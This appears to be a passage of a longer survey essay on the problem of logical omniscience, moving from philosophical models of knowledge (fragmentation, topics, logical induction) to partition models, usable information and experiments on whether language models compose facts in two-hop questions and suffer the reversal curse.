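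| She cannot compute the answer, and the modeller does not know her method | Awareness set or list of known sentences | Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper has decrypted a message |
| She regards both answers as possible | Impossible worlds | She wonders whether 8,633 is prime |

### Ignorance about words

Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, trace the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's defence of ordinary possible worlds to his account of belief. On that account, to believe something is to be in a state that, under optimal conditions, a person is in only if it is true. If P implies Q, a state that indicates P in this way also indicates Q. Belief is therefore closed under logical consequence, and it is natural to identify what someone believes with a set of possible worlds.

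On this view, everyone believes the necessary truth expressed by the sentence "8,633 is 89 times 97", but most people do not know that the sentence expresses it. Schwarz compares this to someone walking around in a T-shirt who may be sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but say that he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. The two temperatures are the same, and he is only unsure how the Fahrenheit scale works.

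The philosopher Hartry Field objected that beliefs about words don't explain what people do. One person may believe that she can trisect a 60-degree angle, and another that a particular map needs more than four colours. Neither belief can be true, but the first person picks up a compass and the second picks up coloured pencils.

Stalnaker himself acknowledged another difficulty, that facts about words have consequences too. Someone may know what the digits stand for, the multiplication table and the rules for carrying. Together, these facts imply that the sentence "8,633 is 89 times 97" is true. If her knowledge of language is closed under logical consequence, she also knows that the sentence is true.

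### Beliefs in separate compartments

To avoid this result, Stalnaker adopted *fragmentation*, an idea that David Lewis also developed in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). On this view, a person has several belief states, or fragments, that guide her in different situations. Each fragment is consistent and closed under consequence, but she might never combine beliefs from different fragments.

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn this idea into a decision theory. In their example, two people who can both spell "dreamt" try to find an English word ending in "mt" for a crossword. Only one succeeds. The other could use the word in an essay and would recognise it if someone mentioned it, but can't think of it for the crossword.

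They represent such a person with an *access table*, which assigns a probability function to each kind of situation. For someone who has learned that 89 times 97 is 8,633, part of the table might look like this:

| Situation | Probability she gives to "8,633 is 89 times 97" |
|---|---|
| Someone asks her for 89 times 97 | Close to 1 |
| Someone asks her for the prime factors of 8,633 | Low |

In each situation, she should choose the action with the highest expected utility according to the probabilities in that row. This is why it can be rational to look up an answer that logic already determines. In another of their examples, Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds, but he has accidentally left the answer on a note. The standard theory assigns the correct answer probability 1, which implies that Watson would gain nothing by looking at the note.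 The probability is lower in the row for his actual situation, so he should look.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* contrasts fragmentation with an explanation based on limits in how people process the representations they have. Schwarz also emphasises retrieval, since the necessary information may be in memory but poorly indexed, or in a format that is hard to convert.

### What a sentence is about

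*The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Hawke, Özgün and Berto, 2019) combines fragmentation with a finer account of content, in which each sentence has a topic as well as a set of worlds. An agent knows a sentence in a given frame of mind if and only if the sentence is true in every world of that frame and its topic is part of the frame's topic.

Stalnaker gives the example of King William III of England. He might have known that England could avoid war with France, but he couldn't have known that it could avoid nuclear war, because he had no concept of nuclear weapons. Similarly, someone may know a good deal about 8,633 without having thought about 89 or 97, its prime factors.

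But topics don't explain the ignorance of someone who has considered the question. A person can know that 8,633 either is or is not 89 times 97 without knowing that it is. This trivial truth has the same topic as the factorization and is true in the same worlds, so the theory implies that she knows the factorization too. Hawke and colleagues admit that this is implausible for hard mathematical problems. They consider changing their account of when one content is part of another, or allowing mathematically impossible worlds.

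*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) applies the same approach to ignorance. An agent is ignorant of whether a sentence is true if she does not grasp its topic, or if she considers possible both a world where it is true and one where it is false. The factorization is true in every world, so here too, anyone who grasps its topic does not count as ignorant of it.

Hawke and colleagues also argue that combining facts can destroy knowledge. Mary has checked her tax return carefully and knows that it contains no mistakes. In another frame of mind, she knows that her reliable accountant has reported a mistake. The accountant is wrong, but when Mary puts the two facts together, she reasonably begins to doubt her own checking and no longer knows that the return is correct.

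### Probabilities for unproved sentences

A different approach is to model how an agent's confidence in mathematical sentences should change as she calculates. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in sentences. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so the share's price serves as the agent's probability for that sentence. Each day, a theorem prover adds to the list of proved sentences and the agent sets new prices.

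The prices form a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit them, which means making unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. The traders' holdings are valued in every way consistent with what has been proved so far.

Suppose a share pays $1 if 8,633 is 89 times 97, and costs 50 cents on the first day. Once the theorem prover has proved the sentence, the price must approach $1. If it stayed at 50 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 50 cents each time.

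Suppose a simple rule generates one true sentence each day, but the proofs become so long that the theorem prover falls steadily further behind. A trader can follow the rule and buy each day's sentence. The condition rules out endless profits, so the price of each day's sentence must approach $1, even though its proof is still far off. If no efficient strategy can find a pattern in a sequence, prices settle at the observed frequency of true sentences. For example, if distant digits of π look random to every efficient trader, the probability that a given one is a 7 approaches 1/10.

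Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. Each day, it simulates a growing collection of traders and searches for prices at which they can gain almost nothing as a group. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

### Can a model avoid both emptiness and omniscience?

All these proposals face the problem that a model that allows every failure of inference predicts nothing. Halpern and Pucella show that an agent can know exactly the sentences in any finite set, so it can know "it is sunny and windy" without knowing "it is sunny". They prove that no special law of knowledge holds in all models of these four kinds.

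The obvious remedy is to require the agent to make easy inferences, but Elga and Rayo show that this requires her to make hard ones too. Take a chain of sentences A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, each of which obviously implies the next. Suppose she never gives a sentence a higher probability than one it obviously implies. Then:

p(A₁) ≤ p(A₂) ≤ … ≤ p(Aₙ)

So she must give Aₙ at least as high a probability as A₁, however hard it is to see that A₁ implies Aₙ. If she is certain of the rules of arithmetic, a long enough chain of easy steps makes her certain of the factorization.

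An algorithm with a limit on its steps avoids the dilemma by letting even an easy inference fail where the limit falls. The agent who divides by the first 20 primes does not know that 8,633 is composite, but she knows that 8,639 is, because its factor 53 is the 16th prime. If someone knew that 8,633 is composite but not that 8,639 is, that would be evidence against this model of her. Halpern and Pucella's test for impossible worlds can set the same limit. In both cases the predictions come from the choice of procedure or test, which the general theory does not supply.

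Logical induction restricts the agent only in the long run. If the prices on the first million days were replaced with arbitrary ones, the market would still be a logical inductor. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether an agent will know on a particular day that 8,633 is 89 times 97.

Lipman's theory excludes agents with a fixed amount of time to think. In his model, if one message conveys a second and the second conveys a third, then the first must also convey the third. But an agent might have time to get from the first message to the second, or from the second to the third, but not both. Lipman acknowledges that his states can't represent such an agent.

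Fragmentation limits inference between fragments but not within them. Bjerring and Tang call this the problem of *local omniscience*. If one fragment contains the premises and the rules of inference, it also contains every conclusion that follows, however long the proof. Stalnaker could spread the premises and rules across fragments to avoid this, but people can surely keep a few axioms and a simple rule in mind together. The same problem affects the model of Hawke and colleagues, in which an agent knows every consequence that stays within the topic of a single frame of mind. Schwarz adds that people can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight, and that the fragmentation models he knows of don't explain this.

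Elga and Rayo limit the inference steps an agent must take to the sentences she is attending to. If she understands "and", "or" and "not", she must apply them correctly to those sentences, but not to all sentences at once. Each easy inference is available in some row of her access table, but no single row has to contain them all.

In this model, the agent thinks by attending to one group of sentences after another and updating the table on what becomes obvious. For example, suppose one of Moriarty's associates offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson does not see this at first. He works through its parts, using what he learns from each one when he considers the next. By the end he gives the sentence a probability of 0 and declines the bet.

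How far the agent gets depends on how long he keeps thinking, which he can choose by weighing the benefits and drawbacks. But he may also have to think about whether to keep thinking, which could lead to a regress, and Elga and Rayo leave that problem open. Bjerring and Tang argue that their objection applies to this theory too. Much depends on whether an agent who uses a rule of inference knows the general rule or only how it applies to the sentences in front of him. If he knows the general rule, all of its consequences follow within a single row.

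Even the limited requirement can be too strict. Suppose a poker player is attending to the sentences "the next card is an ace" and "the next card is a heart". She assigns a probability of 4/52 to the first, 13/52 to the second, and 1/52 to both being true. The theory requires her to assign 16/52 to the card being an ace or a heart, though few people would see this immediately. Elga and Rayo accept this criticism, which they credit to the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci. They expect that what ordinary people find obvious is too messy for any concise mathematical description.

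## What does a partition model say when applied to a language model?

Every example so far began with a given state space and possibility correspondence. For a language model, someone has to choose both, and what the language model counts as knowing depends heavily on those choices.

Computer scientists faced this problem in the 1980s, when they began to describe what machines know. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) distinguishes two approaches. One is to look for data structures in the machine that represent facts, such as a list of sentences. The other is to ask what information the machine's state carries, whether or not any part of the machine explicitly represents it. The paper takes the second approach, as does the field's standard textbook, *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995).

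In this framework, every agent has a *local state*, which contains all the information it has access to. A *global state* consists of the local states of all the agents and the state of the environment, meaning everything else that is relevant. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible global state in which the agent has the same local state. Since each global state gives the agent exactly one local state, grouping the global states by the agent's local state always produces a partition.

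For example, *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes a computer that sends a packet of data over a network. When the computer receives an acknowledgement, it knows that the packet has arrived and can safely discard its copy. It knows this because an acknowledgement never comes unless the packet has arrived, even if nothing in its program represents arrival. On this definition even a wire can know things, and *Reasoning About Knowledge* says it is useful to treat wires as agents.

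### Choosing the states, the agent and the local state

Deciding what belongs in a local state can be hard. Fagin and colleagues ask, for example, whether a poker player's state should include his unhappy childhood. Three such questions arise for a language model.

The answer depends partly on what the states are. If they are prompts, the weights are the same in every state, and the events are facts about the prompt, such as whether it contains a date. If the states are whole worlds, each with the training text it would have produced, the weights vary too, and the events can be facts such as Paris being the capital of France. The model knows this fact if it is true in every world that could have led to the same weights and prompt. But a world in which all the encyclopedias and newspapers were wrong about the French capital could have produced the same training text. If the state space includes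 that world, the model does not know that Paris is the capital. *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* makes the general point that what a machine knows depends on which other situations are possible, as well as on its local state.

The partition also depends on what counts as the agent. With prompts as states, if the agent is the weights alone, all the prompts share one cell, because the weights are the same for every prompt. Counting the prompt as part of the agent gives each prompt its own cell. A whole conversation also includes the model's own output, and each new token can split the cells further. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi point out that knowledge can accumulate without loss only if there is enough memory for the whole history. A language model meets this condition as long as the conversation fits into its context window, the longest text it can process at once. When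 earlier text drops out of the window, cells can merge again.

A partition model must also specify which internal state counts as the local state. As a rule of thumb, *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) includes the information that the agent may use when choosing its actions. At each layer, a language model computes separate activations for every position in the text. The next token's probabilities depend directly only on the final layer's activations at the last position. But in the middle layers, the last position can still draw on activations at earlier positions, so the local state there should include the activations at every position.

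### A partition at every layer

Suppose the states are prompts and the local state is the full set of activations at layer ℓ. With fixed weights, a forward pass is deterministic, so each prompt x produces one set of activations, fₗ(x). The possibility correspondence is:

Pₗ(x) = {x′ : fₗ(x′) = fₗ(x)}

These sets form a partition. Gottwald and Braun, in *On the Structure of Information*, explain that any observation that is a function of the state partitions the states in this way, and that a finer partition means a more informative observation. Cells can merge from one layer to the next, but they can't split. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so two prompts with the same activations at one layer have the same activations at all later ones.

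For example, a toy network receives a prompt reporting the results of two fair coin tosses (HH, HT, TH or TT) and must determine whether the coins match. The input represents heads as 1 and tails as 0. The first layer adds the two numbers, and the second subtracts 1 and takes the absolute value.

| Stage | Activations for HH, HT, TH and TT | Cells | Information about the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
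| Input | (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | {HH}, {HT}, {TH}, {TT} | 2 bits |
| First layer | 2, 1, 1, 0 | {HH}, {HT, TH}, {TT} | 1.5 bits |
| Second layer | 1, 0, 0, 1 | {HH, TT}, {HT, TH} | 1 bit |

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The network loses half a bit at each layer.

Let F be the event that the first coin landed heads, {HH, HT}. At the input, K(F) = F. After the first layer, K(F) = {HH}, and after the second, K(F) = ∅, because the network has discarded information its task does not require. Now let M be the event that the coins match, {HH, TT}. M is a union of cells at every stage, so K(M) = M throughout. The network therefore counts as knowing whether the coins match before it has computed anything.

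Fagin, Halpern and Vardi acknowledge that this kind of knowledge is external. A machine can't use it to answer questions, and they intend it for designers who reason about a system from outside. This causes no trouble in the packet example, because an engineer worked out in advance what an acknowledgement implies and wrote the program accordingly. Nobody has done this for a language model, and people usually want to find out whether the model can draw the conclusion itself.

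### What a perfect probe would measure

The loss of information from layer to layer is an instance of a general law, the *data-processing inequality*. The *mutual information* I(T; R) is the amount by which observing R reduces uncertainty about T. For any function f,

I(T; f(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

So no computation on R can add information about T.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues worked out what this implies for probes. Researchers had trained probes to read grammar from the activations of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For instance, a probe might have to identify "love" as the subject of "love is blind" but the object of "greed can blind love". In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang had asked whether a probe's success shows that the activations encode grammar or only that the probe has learned the task. Many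 researchers preferred simple probes for this reason.

Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction. If the aim is to measure mutual information, the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex, because a probe's errors make the estimate too low. They also assume that no two sentences produce the same activations. An unlimited observer could then recover the sentence from the activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore reveal something about the language but nothing about BERT.

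Their experiments covered eleven languages and compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same representation in every sentence. BERT's activations should contain at least as much information, since they also reflect the rest of the sentence. But when probes were used to identify parts of speech, the estimate for BERT was higher in only five languages. In the other six, it was equal or slightly lower, and a lower estimate would be impossible with perfect probes. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training a probe on limited data. They had measured the information their probes could extract, and they called for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

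### Does every prompt have its own cell?

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves the assumption that different sentences produce different activations in the kind of network behind most chatbots, which processes text from left to right. Such a network is *injective* with probability 1, meaning that any two different prompts give different activations at the last position. The proof assumes that the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, the network's components are smooth functions, and training takes a finite number of ordinary gradient steps.

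The proof runs as follows:

1. For two given prompts, the squared distance between their last-position activations is a function of the weights. Because the components are smooth in a strong sense (*real-analytic*), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of hitting it.
2. For any two prompts, one can construct weights that give them different activations. This excludes the first possibility.
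3. There are only finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, so with probability 1 the initial weights separate all of them.
4. A training step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it onto one of these thin sets. Training therefore preserves the property.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for different prompts that produce the same activations. They compared 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, and found none. For two of the models, they then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and none matched. They also found no matches when they stored the weights in only four or eight bits.

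The toy network merges prompts only because it gives the two coins exactly equal weight. If the first layer multiplies the second coin's number by 1.001 before adding, the second layer's activations become 1.001, 0, 0.001 and 1. With a cut-off at 0.5, the network still gives the same answers. But all four activations now differ, two pairs by only 0.001, so K(F) = F at every stage and the network counts as knowing how the first coin landed.

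The theorem concerns exact real numbers, but computers round, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes when it extends the result from activations to next-token probabilities. With rounding, some prompts must share a cell. For example, 4,096 activations of 16 bits each can hold at most 65,536 bits, but specifying an arbitrary 10,000-token prompt from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 170,000 bits, so there are more such prompts than possible combinations of activation values. Most of these prompts are meaningless strings, however, and the tests suggest that collisions between ordinary prompts are extremely rare.

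If each prompt has its own cell, then K(E) = E for every event E about the prompt. A model that receives a chess position counts as knowing whether White can force a win, and one that receives an encrypted message and its public key counts as knowing the original text. All layers have the same partition, so the partition can't show at which layer the model works something out. The theorem also holds for the random weights at the start of training, so an untrained network that produces gibberish counts as knowing as much about its prompt as the trained one. The partition therefore can't show what the model has learned about its prompts.

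Even recovering the prompt from a model's activations takes computation. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that tries tokens at each position in turn until the activations match. With GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, in 28 seconds on average. But the algorithm needs the activations at every position. In principle, the activations at the last position are enough to identify the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave the search for an efficient way to recover it from those alone to future work.

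### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure only the information that a limited reader can extract. They first specify a *predictive family* V, the set of prediction rules available to the reader. Each rule f takes an observation x, or no observation (∅), and returns a probability for every possible value of the quantity Y. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any rule in V can reach or approach:

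H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

The penalty is 0 if the rule gave the true value a probability of 1, 1 bit if it gave it 1/2, and 2 bits if it gave it 1/4. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for a reader who observes nothing. The *usable information* that X provides about Y is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The family V must allow the reader to ignore the observation, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information.

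In the toy network, let Y be whether the coins match, and let V contain the rules that take a weighted sum of the activations, add a constant and convert the result into a probability, with higher sums giving higher probabilities. Without any observation, the best prediction is 1/2, with a penalty of 1 bit. At the input, with weights a and b, the weighted sums are a + b for HH, a for HT, b for TH and 0 for TT. The sums for HH and TT total a + b, as do the sums for HT and TH, so no choice of weights makes both matching sums higher than both of the others. The best rule still predicts 1/2, and the usable information is 0.

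The first layer's count doesn't help, because the non-matching prompts have the middle value. After the second layer, a rule can get arbitrarily close to certainty, and the usable information is 1 bit. Mutual information about the match is 1 bit at every stage, so only usable information shows that the network has computed something.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the same effect with encryption. An intercepted message may have high mutual information with an opponent's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. But it has almost no usable information for a reader with realistic computing power until someone decrypts it. Processing can therefore increase usable information, which the data-processing inequality rules out for mutual information. X may also provide far more usable information about Y than Y does about X, because some functions are easy to compute but, cryptographers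 assume, very hard to reverse.

The result depends on V. If the reader in the toy network had its own hidden layer, it could compute the match from the input, and the usable information would be 1 bit from the start. Xu and colleagues note that a family that is too simple may miss the relationship between X and Y, while a complex one may overfit when usable information is estimated from limited data. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the example of linear predictors, which may extract little information about Y from activations that encode it in a highly nonlinear form, even if the activations have high mutual information with Y.

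The natural way to judge what a model itself knows at a given layer is by what the rest of the model can compute from that layer. A probe is only a substitute for the later layers. A powerful probe may extract an answer that they can't compute, and a simple one may miss an answer that they can.

### What a limited learner can extract from data

Usable information applies most directly to a model's activations on a given prompt. A related measure concerns what a learner can extract from a whole data set, and so what training can put into the weights. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. They pick the program P* that minimizes

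|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with this time limit can find. The second term, computed for P*, is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to that learner.

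Pseudorandom numbers show the effect of the limit. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a generator can stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. The sequence contains no more information than the seed for an observer with unlimited computation, but for an efficient learner it has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity.

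Finzi and colleagues tested the idea with rows of 64 cells, each either 0 or 1. A fixed rule updates each cell based on its own value and its two neighbours' values, and is applied 48 times. They trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Under rule 15, the models learned to do this quickly, and the epiplexity was low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the entropy was high and the epiplexity was again low. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly and extracted a lot of structure.

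In all three cases the first row determines the last, so under a partition model, anyone who sees the first row knows the last. The rule 30 models received the full first row but could not predict the outcome.

More computation generally lets a learner find more structure. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games, placing either the moves or the final position first. Prediction is harder when the position comes first, because the model has to infer how the game got there. The models extracted more structure from this order, but the difference disappeared with little computing power. Finzi and colleagues can't search through all programs, so they use neural networks to estimate these quantities. The estimates from their two methods often differ severalfold, although the methods usually rank data sets similarly.

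### Information carried and usable knowledge

"The model knows it" can therefore mean two things. *Information carried* is what an observer with unlimited computing power could infer from the model's internal state. *Usable knowledge* is what the model itself can work out and act on within a stated limit on computation. As Halpern and Pucella describe it, algorithmic knowledge is a form of usable knowledge in which the agent's procedure sets the limit.

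A partition describes the information a network carries, which has all six properties of K whatever the network computes, but usable knowledge need not have them. Suppose a reader of the toy network's input can form one weighted sum and compare it with one cut-off. It can detect two heads, because the numbers add up to more than 1.5 only in that case. It can also detect two tails, because the numbers add up to less than 0.5 only in that case. Either result implies that the coins match, but no single weighted sum and cut-off can detect a match. This reader's usable knowledge therefore violates monotonicity, even though the activations it reads form a perfect partition.

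The limit also has to specify how long the model may work. A language model might fail to factor 8,633 in a single forward pass but succeed after writing out trial divisions. The written steps add to the model's usable knowledge, even though they add no information about the answer, which the prompt already determined.

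## Do language models know what follows from the facts they know?

In a partition model, knowledge is closed under consequence. If two events E and F together imply a third event G, so that E ∩ F ⊆ G, then

K(E) ∩ K(F) ⊆ K(G)

A language model's usable knowledge need not be closed in this way.

Researchers test this with *two-hop questions*, which require a model to combine two facts it knows. For example, to answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", a model must combine the facts that John Lennon performed the song and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the *bridge entity*, which links the two facts but is not named in the question.

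A wrong answer counts against closure only if the model knows both facts. It might never have learned who performed the song. Careful tests therefore check each fact separately and keep only the combined questions for which the model gets both facts right. They also require the model to answer at once, because with chain of thought it could answer the two simple questions in turn.

A model can also answer correctly without combining the facts. Many texts mention "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together, so a model could connect the two without using the fact about Lennon. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* excludes questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the entity linking them was a country, but only 5% of the time when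 it was a year.

### Results for large models

Another way to block shortcuts is to join facts that nobody would normally mention together. One such question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. A January 2026 test used questions like this and gave these results for immediate answers:

| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
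| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

For Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the prompts also listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. This filler gives a model more positions at which to compute but no information about the answer. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro got only 46% of two-hop and 18% of three-hop questions right. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so the test counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but some of the remaining responses may have used hidden reasoning. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

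OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, can handle longer chains. In one informal test, Astra had to work out which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. It was right every time. Its accuracy fell to 70% when Belgrade was described as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, then to 62% when the Danube was described as the longest river through Ulm, and finally to 20% when Ulm was described as Albert Einstein's birthplace. Astra almost certainly knows where Einstein was born, but each extra fact made it less likely to answer correctly.

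These two tests used familiar facts but did not check separately that the models knew every one. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) made that check in *ImplicitHop*. They built chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, and excluded any chain in which the database directly linked two entities that were not neighbours in the chain. They tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with reasoning switched off. When the models had to rely on memory, they correctly answered only 37–64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops, even though they knew every fact involved.

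The same models did far better when the prompt stated the facts. To prevent them from using memory, Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name and mixed in sixteen decoy chains. All three models answered every two-hop question correctly, and at least 94% of three-hop questions. But at six hops, Kimi answered 29% correctly and the other two were at chance.

Models sometimes fail at two-hop questions even when the prompt contains the facts they need. In another of their tests, the prompt described a network of 50 to 60 points by listing which pairs were connected. The models could nearly always name a neighbour of a given point, but could name a point exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. This task is harder than following a single chain, because a point can have several neighbours and the model must exclude any points that are only one step away.

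### Experiments with invented facts

Nobody outside the companies can search the full training data of most large models, so some shortcuts may remain in tests that use real facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They trained four existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a fictional city. The training data contained 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, it also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. The test used the other 243.

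The models recalled the individual facts perfectly and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models whose answer probabilities Balesni and colleagues could measure, the correct city was no more probable than a random one.

But in other versions of the experiment, Llama 3 8B could combine some of the invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes answer who created that person's favourite language. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and correctly answered about 20% of the questions that required both. Since no earlier text could have linked the fictional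 person to the answer, the model must have combined the facts.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled all the training data. They trained small GPT-2-type networks from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had one friend and one enemy. The networks answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly but only about 1% of questions such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?"

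For some of the people, Karmim and colleagues then added sentences that combined two facts. The best of nine mixtures raised two-hop accuracy for these people to 76% on questions the networks had not been trained on. Accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1–2% under all nine. Sentences that named the friend had no effect on their own, while those that left the name out raised accuracy to as much as 71%. They conclude that the networks learned associations about particular people, not a general way of combining facts.

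Their largest network had only 774 million parameters. They argue that size would make no difference, because a larger network would still lack the necessary examples. But Llama 3 8B answered some of the questions in the Scala experiment, even though the fictional people in them had never appeared in combined facts either. So not every entity in a chain needs to have appeared in combined facts.

### Why the second lookup fails

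Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation that fits both results. They trained an eight-layer network on facts written in symbols. It saw every fact on its own, but saw only some of the facts combined with others. They then tested it on new combinations:

| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in combinations | Seen in combinations | Succeeds after long training |
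| Seen only on its own | Seen in combinations | Improves later in training |
| Seen in combinations | Seen only on its own | Stays near chance |
| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | Stays near chance |

Composition depends on whether the network has used the second fact in a combination before. In the Scala experiment, the second fact was a real fact that the original training text may well have combined with others. In the experiments where composition failed completely, the second fact had never been part of a combination.

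To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues traced how the network processes a question.

1. For a single fact, such as "Hay was born in Showing", the lower layers start from the word "Hay" and find the city. The upper layers only convert the result into an output word.
2. For a two-hop question about Russ's spouse, the lower layers find Hay correctly. By the fifth layer, the network has a usable representation of her.
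3. The upper layers must now find Hay's birthplace. But in training on single facts, they never had to look anything up, so they can do this only for facts they have practised in combinations.

As a test, they gave the upper layers extra training on single facts, using internal representations as input instead of words. Two-hop accuracy rose substantially, even though the training included no two-hop questions. An earlier remedy may have failed for the same reason. Balesni and colleagues had forced Llama 3 8B to store the first fact in its lower layers and the second in higher ones, so that it could look them up in the right order. The higher layers contained the second fact, but they had still learned it from sentences that began with the word "Hay".

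Zhang and colleagues also tried a *looped* network, which sends its intermediate results through the same layers again. On the second pass, the layers that can look up Hay's birthplace receive Hay as their input. This network succeeded on all four kinds of question. Astra is reportedly also looped, which could be one reason for its longer chains.

Language models do not easily learn to combine two facts, even when both are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters and at least a trillion tokens of text each. The test prompt gave three people's birth years and then stated, for three other people, whose birth year each of them shared. For example, if Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model had to complete the sentence about Bob's birth year with 1987. Guessing among the three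 years would be right 33.3% of the time, and no model reliably did better. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers, the standard design for chatbots, reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

These models had been trained only to predict text, without the further training that chatbots receive. Allen-Zhu thinks larger ones may well learn the skill, as the perfect two-hop scores in Detkov and colleagues' prompts suggest. He recommends including reasoning examples early in training, because later training tends to sharpen existing skills rather than add missing ones.

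### The reversal curse

A model can also fail to answer a question that requires only one fact. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions about B whose answer was A. A model that had learned "Alice's husband is Bob" might fail to answer "Who is Bob's wife?" They called this the *reversal curse*.

This failure is even more basic for a partition model than the two-hop one, because the agent has nothing to infer. "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Bob's wife is Alice" describe the same event.

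The way models learn helps explain this failure. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" makes "Bob" more probable after a text about Alice, but does not directly make "Alice" more probable after a text about Bob. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that a simplified one-layer network trained only to predict husbands from wives gives every possible wife the same score when given a husband.

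They also partly fixed the problem without training the model on the reversed facts. They added sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob" to the training data. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters then answered about half of the reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before. These sentences are true in every state in which Alice is married, whoever her husband is, so they rule nothing out, but training on them still changed what the model could answer.

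The remedy depends on details that shouldn't affect what someone knows. It failed when Ma and colleagues replaced the sentence about Alice's husband with "The name of Alice is Alice". It worked almost perfectly for people whose "names" were single-token numbers, but only about 10% of the time for three-token names. The model also tended to learn a shortcut and answer that Bob's wife was Bob.

Other remedies hide words and train the model to fill them in. Evidence from *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) suggests that a model trained this way stores two separate facts, one for each direction, instead of one fact that it can use in both. When training never required the models to predict Alice, accuracy on the reversed question fell to 0%. Inside the models, the forward and reverse versions of a fact were far apart, and a linear probe found no consistent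 step from one to the other, though a more complex connection could still exist.

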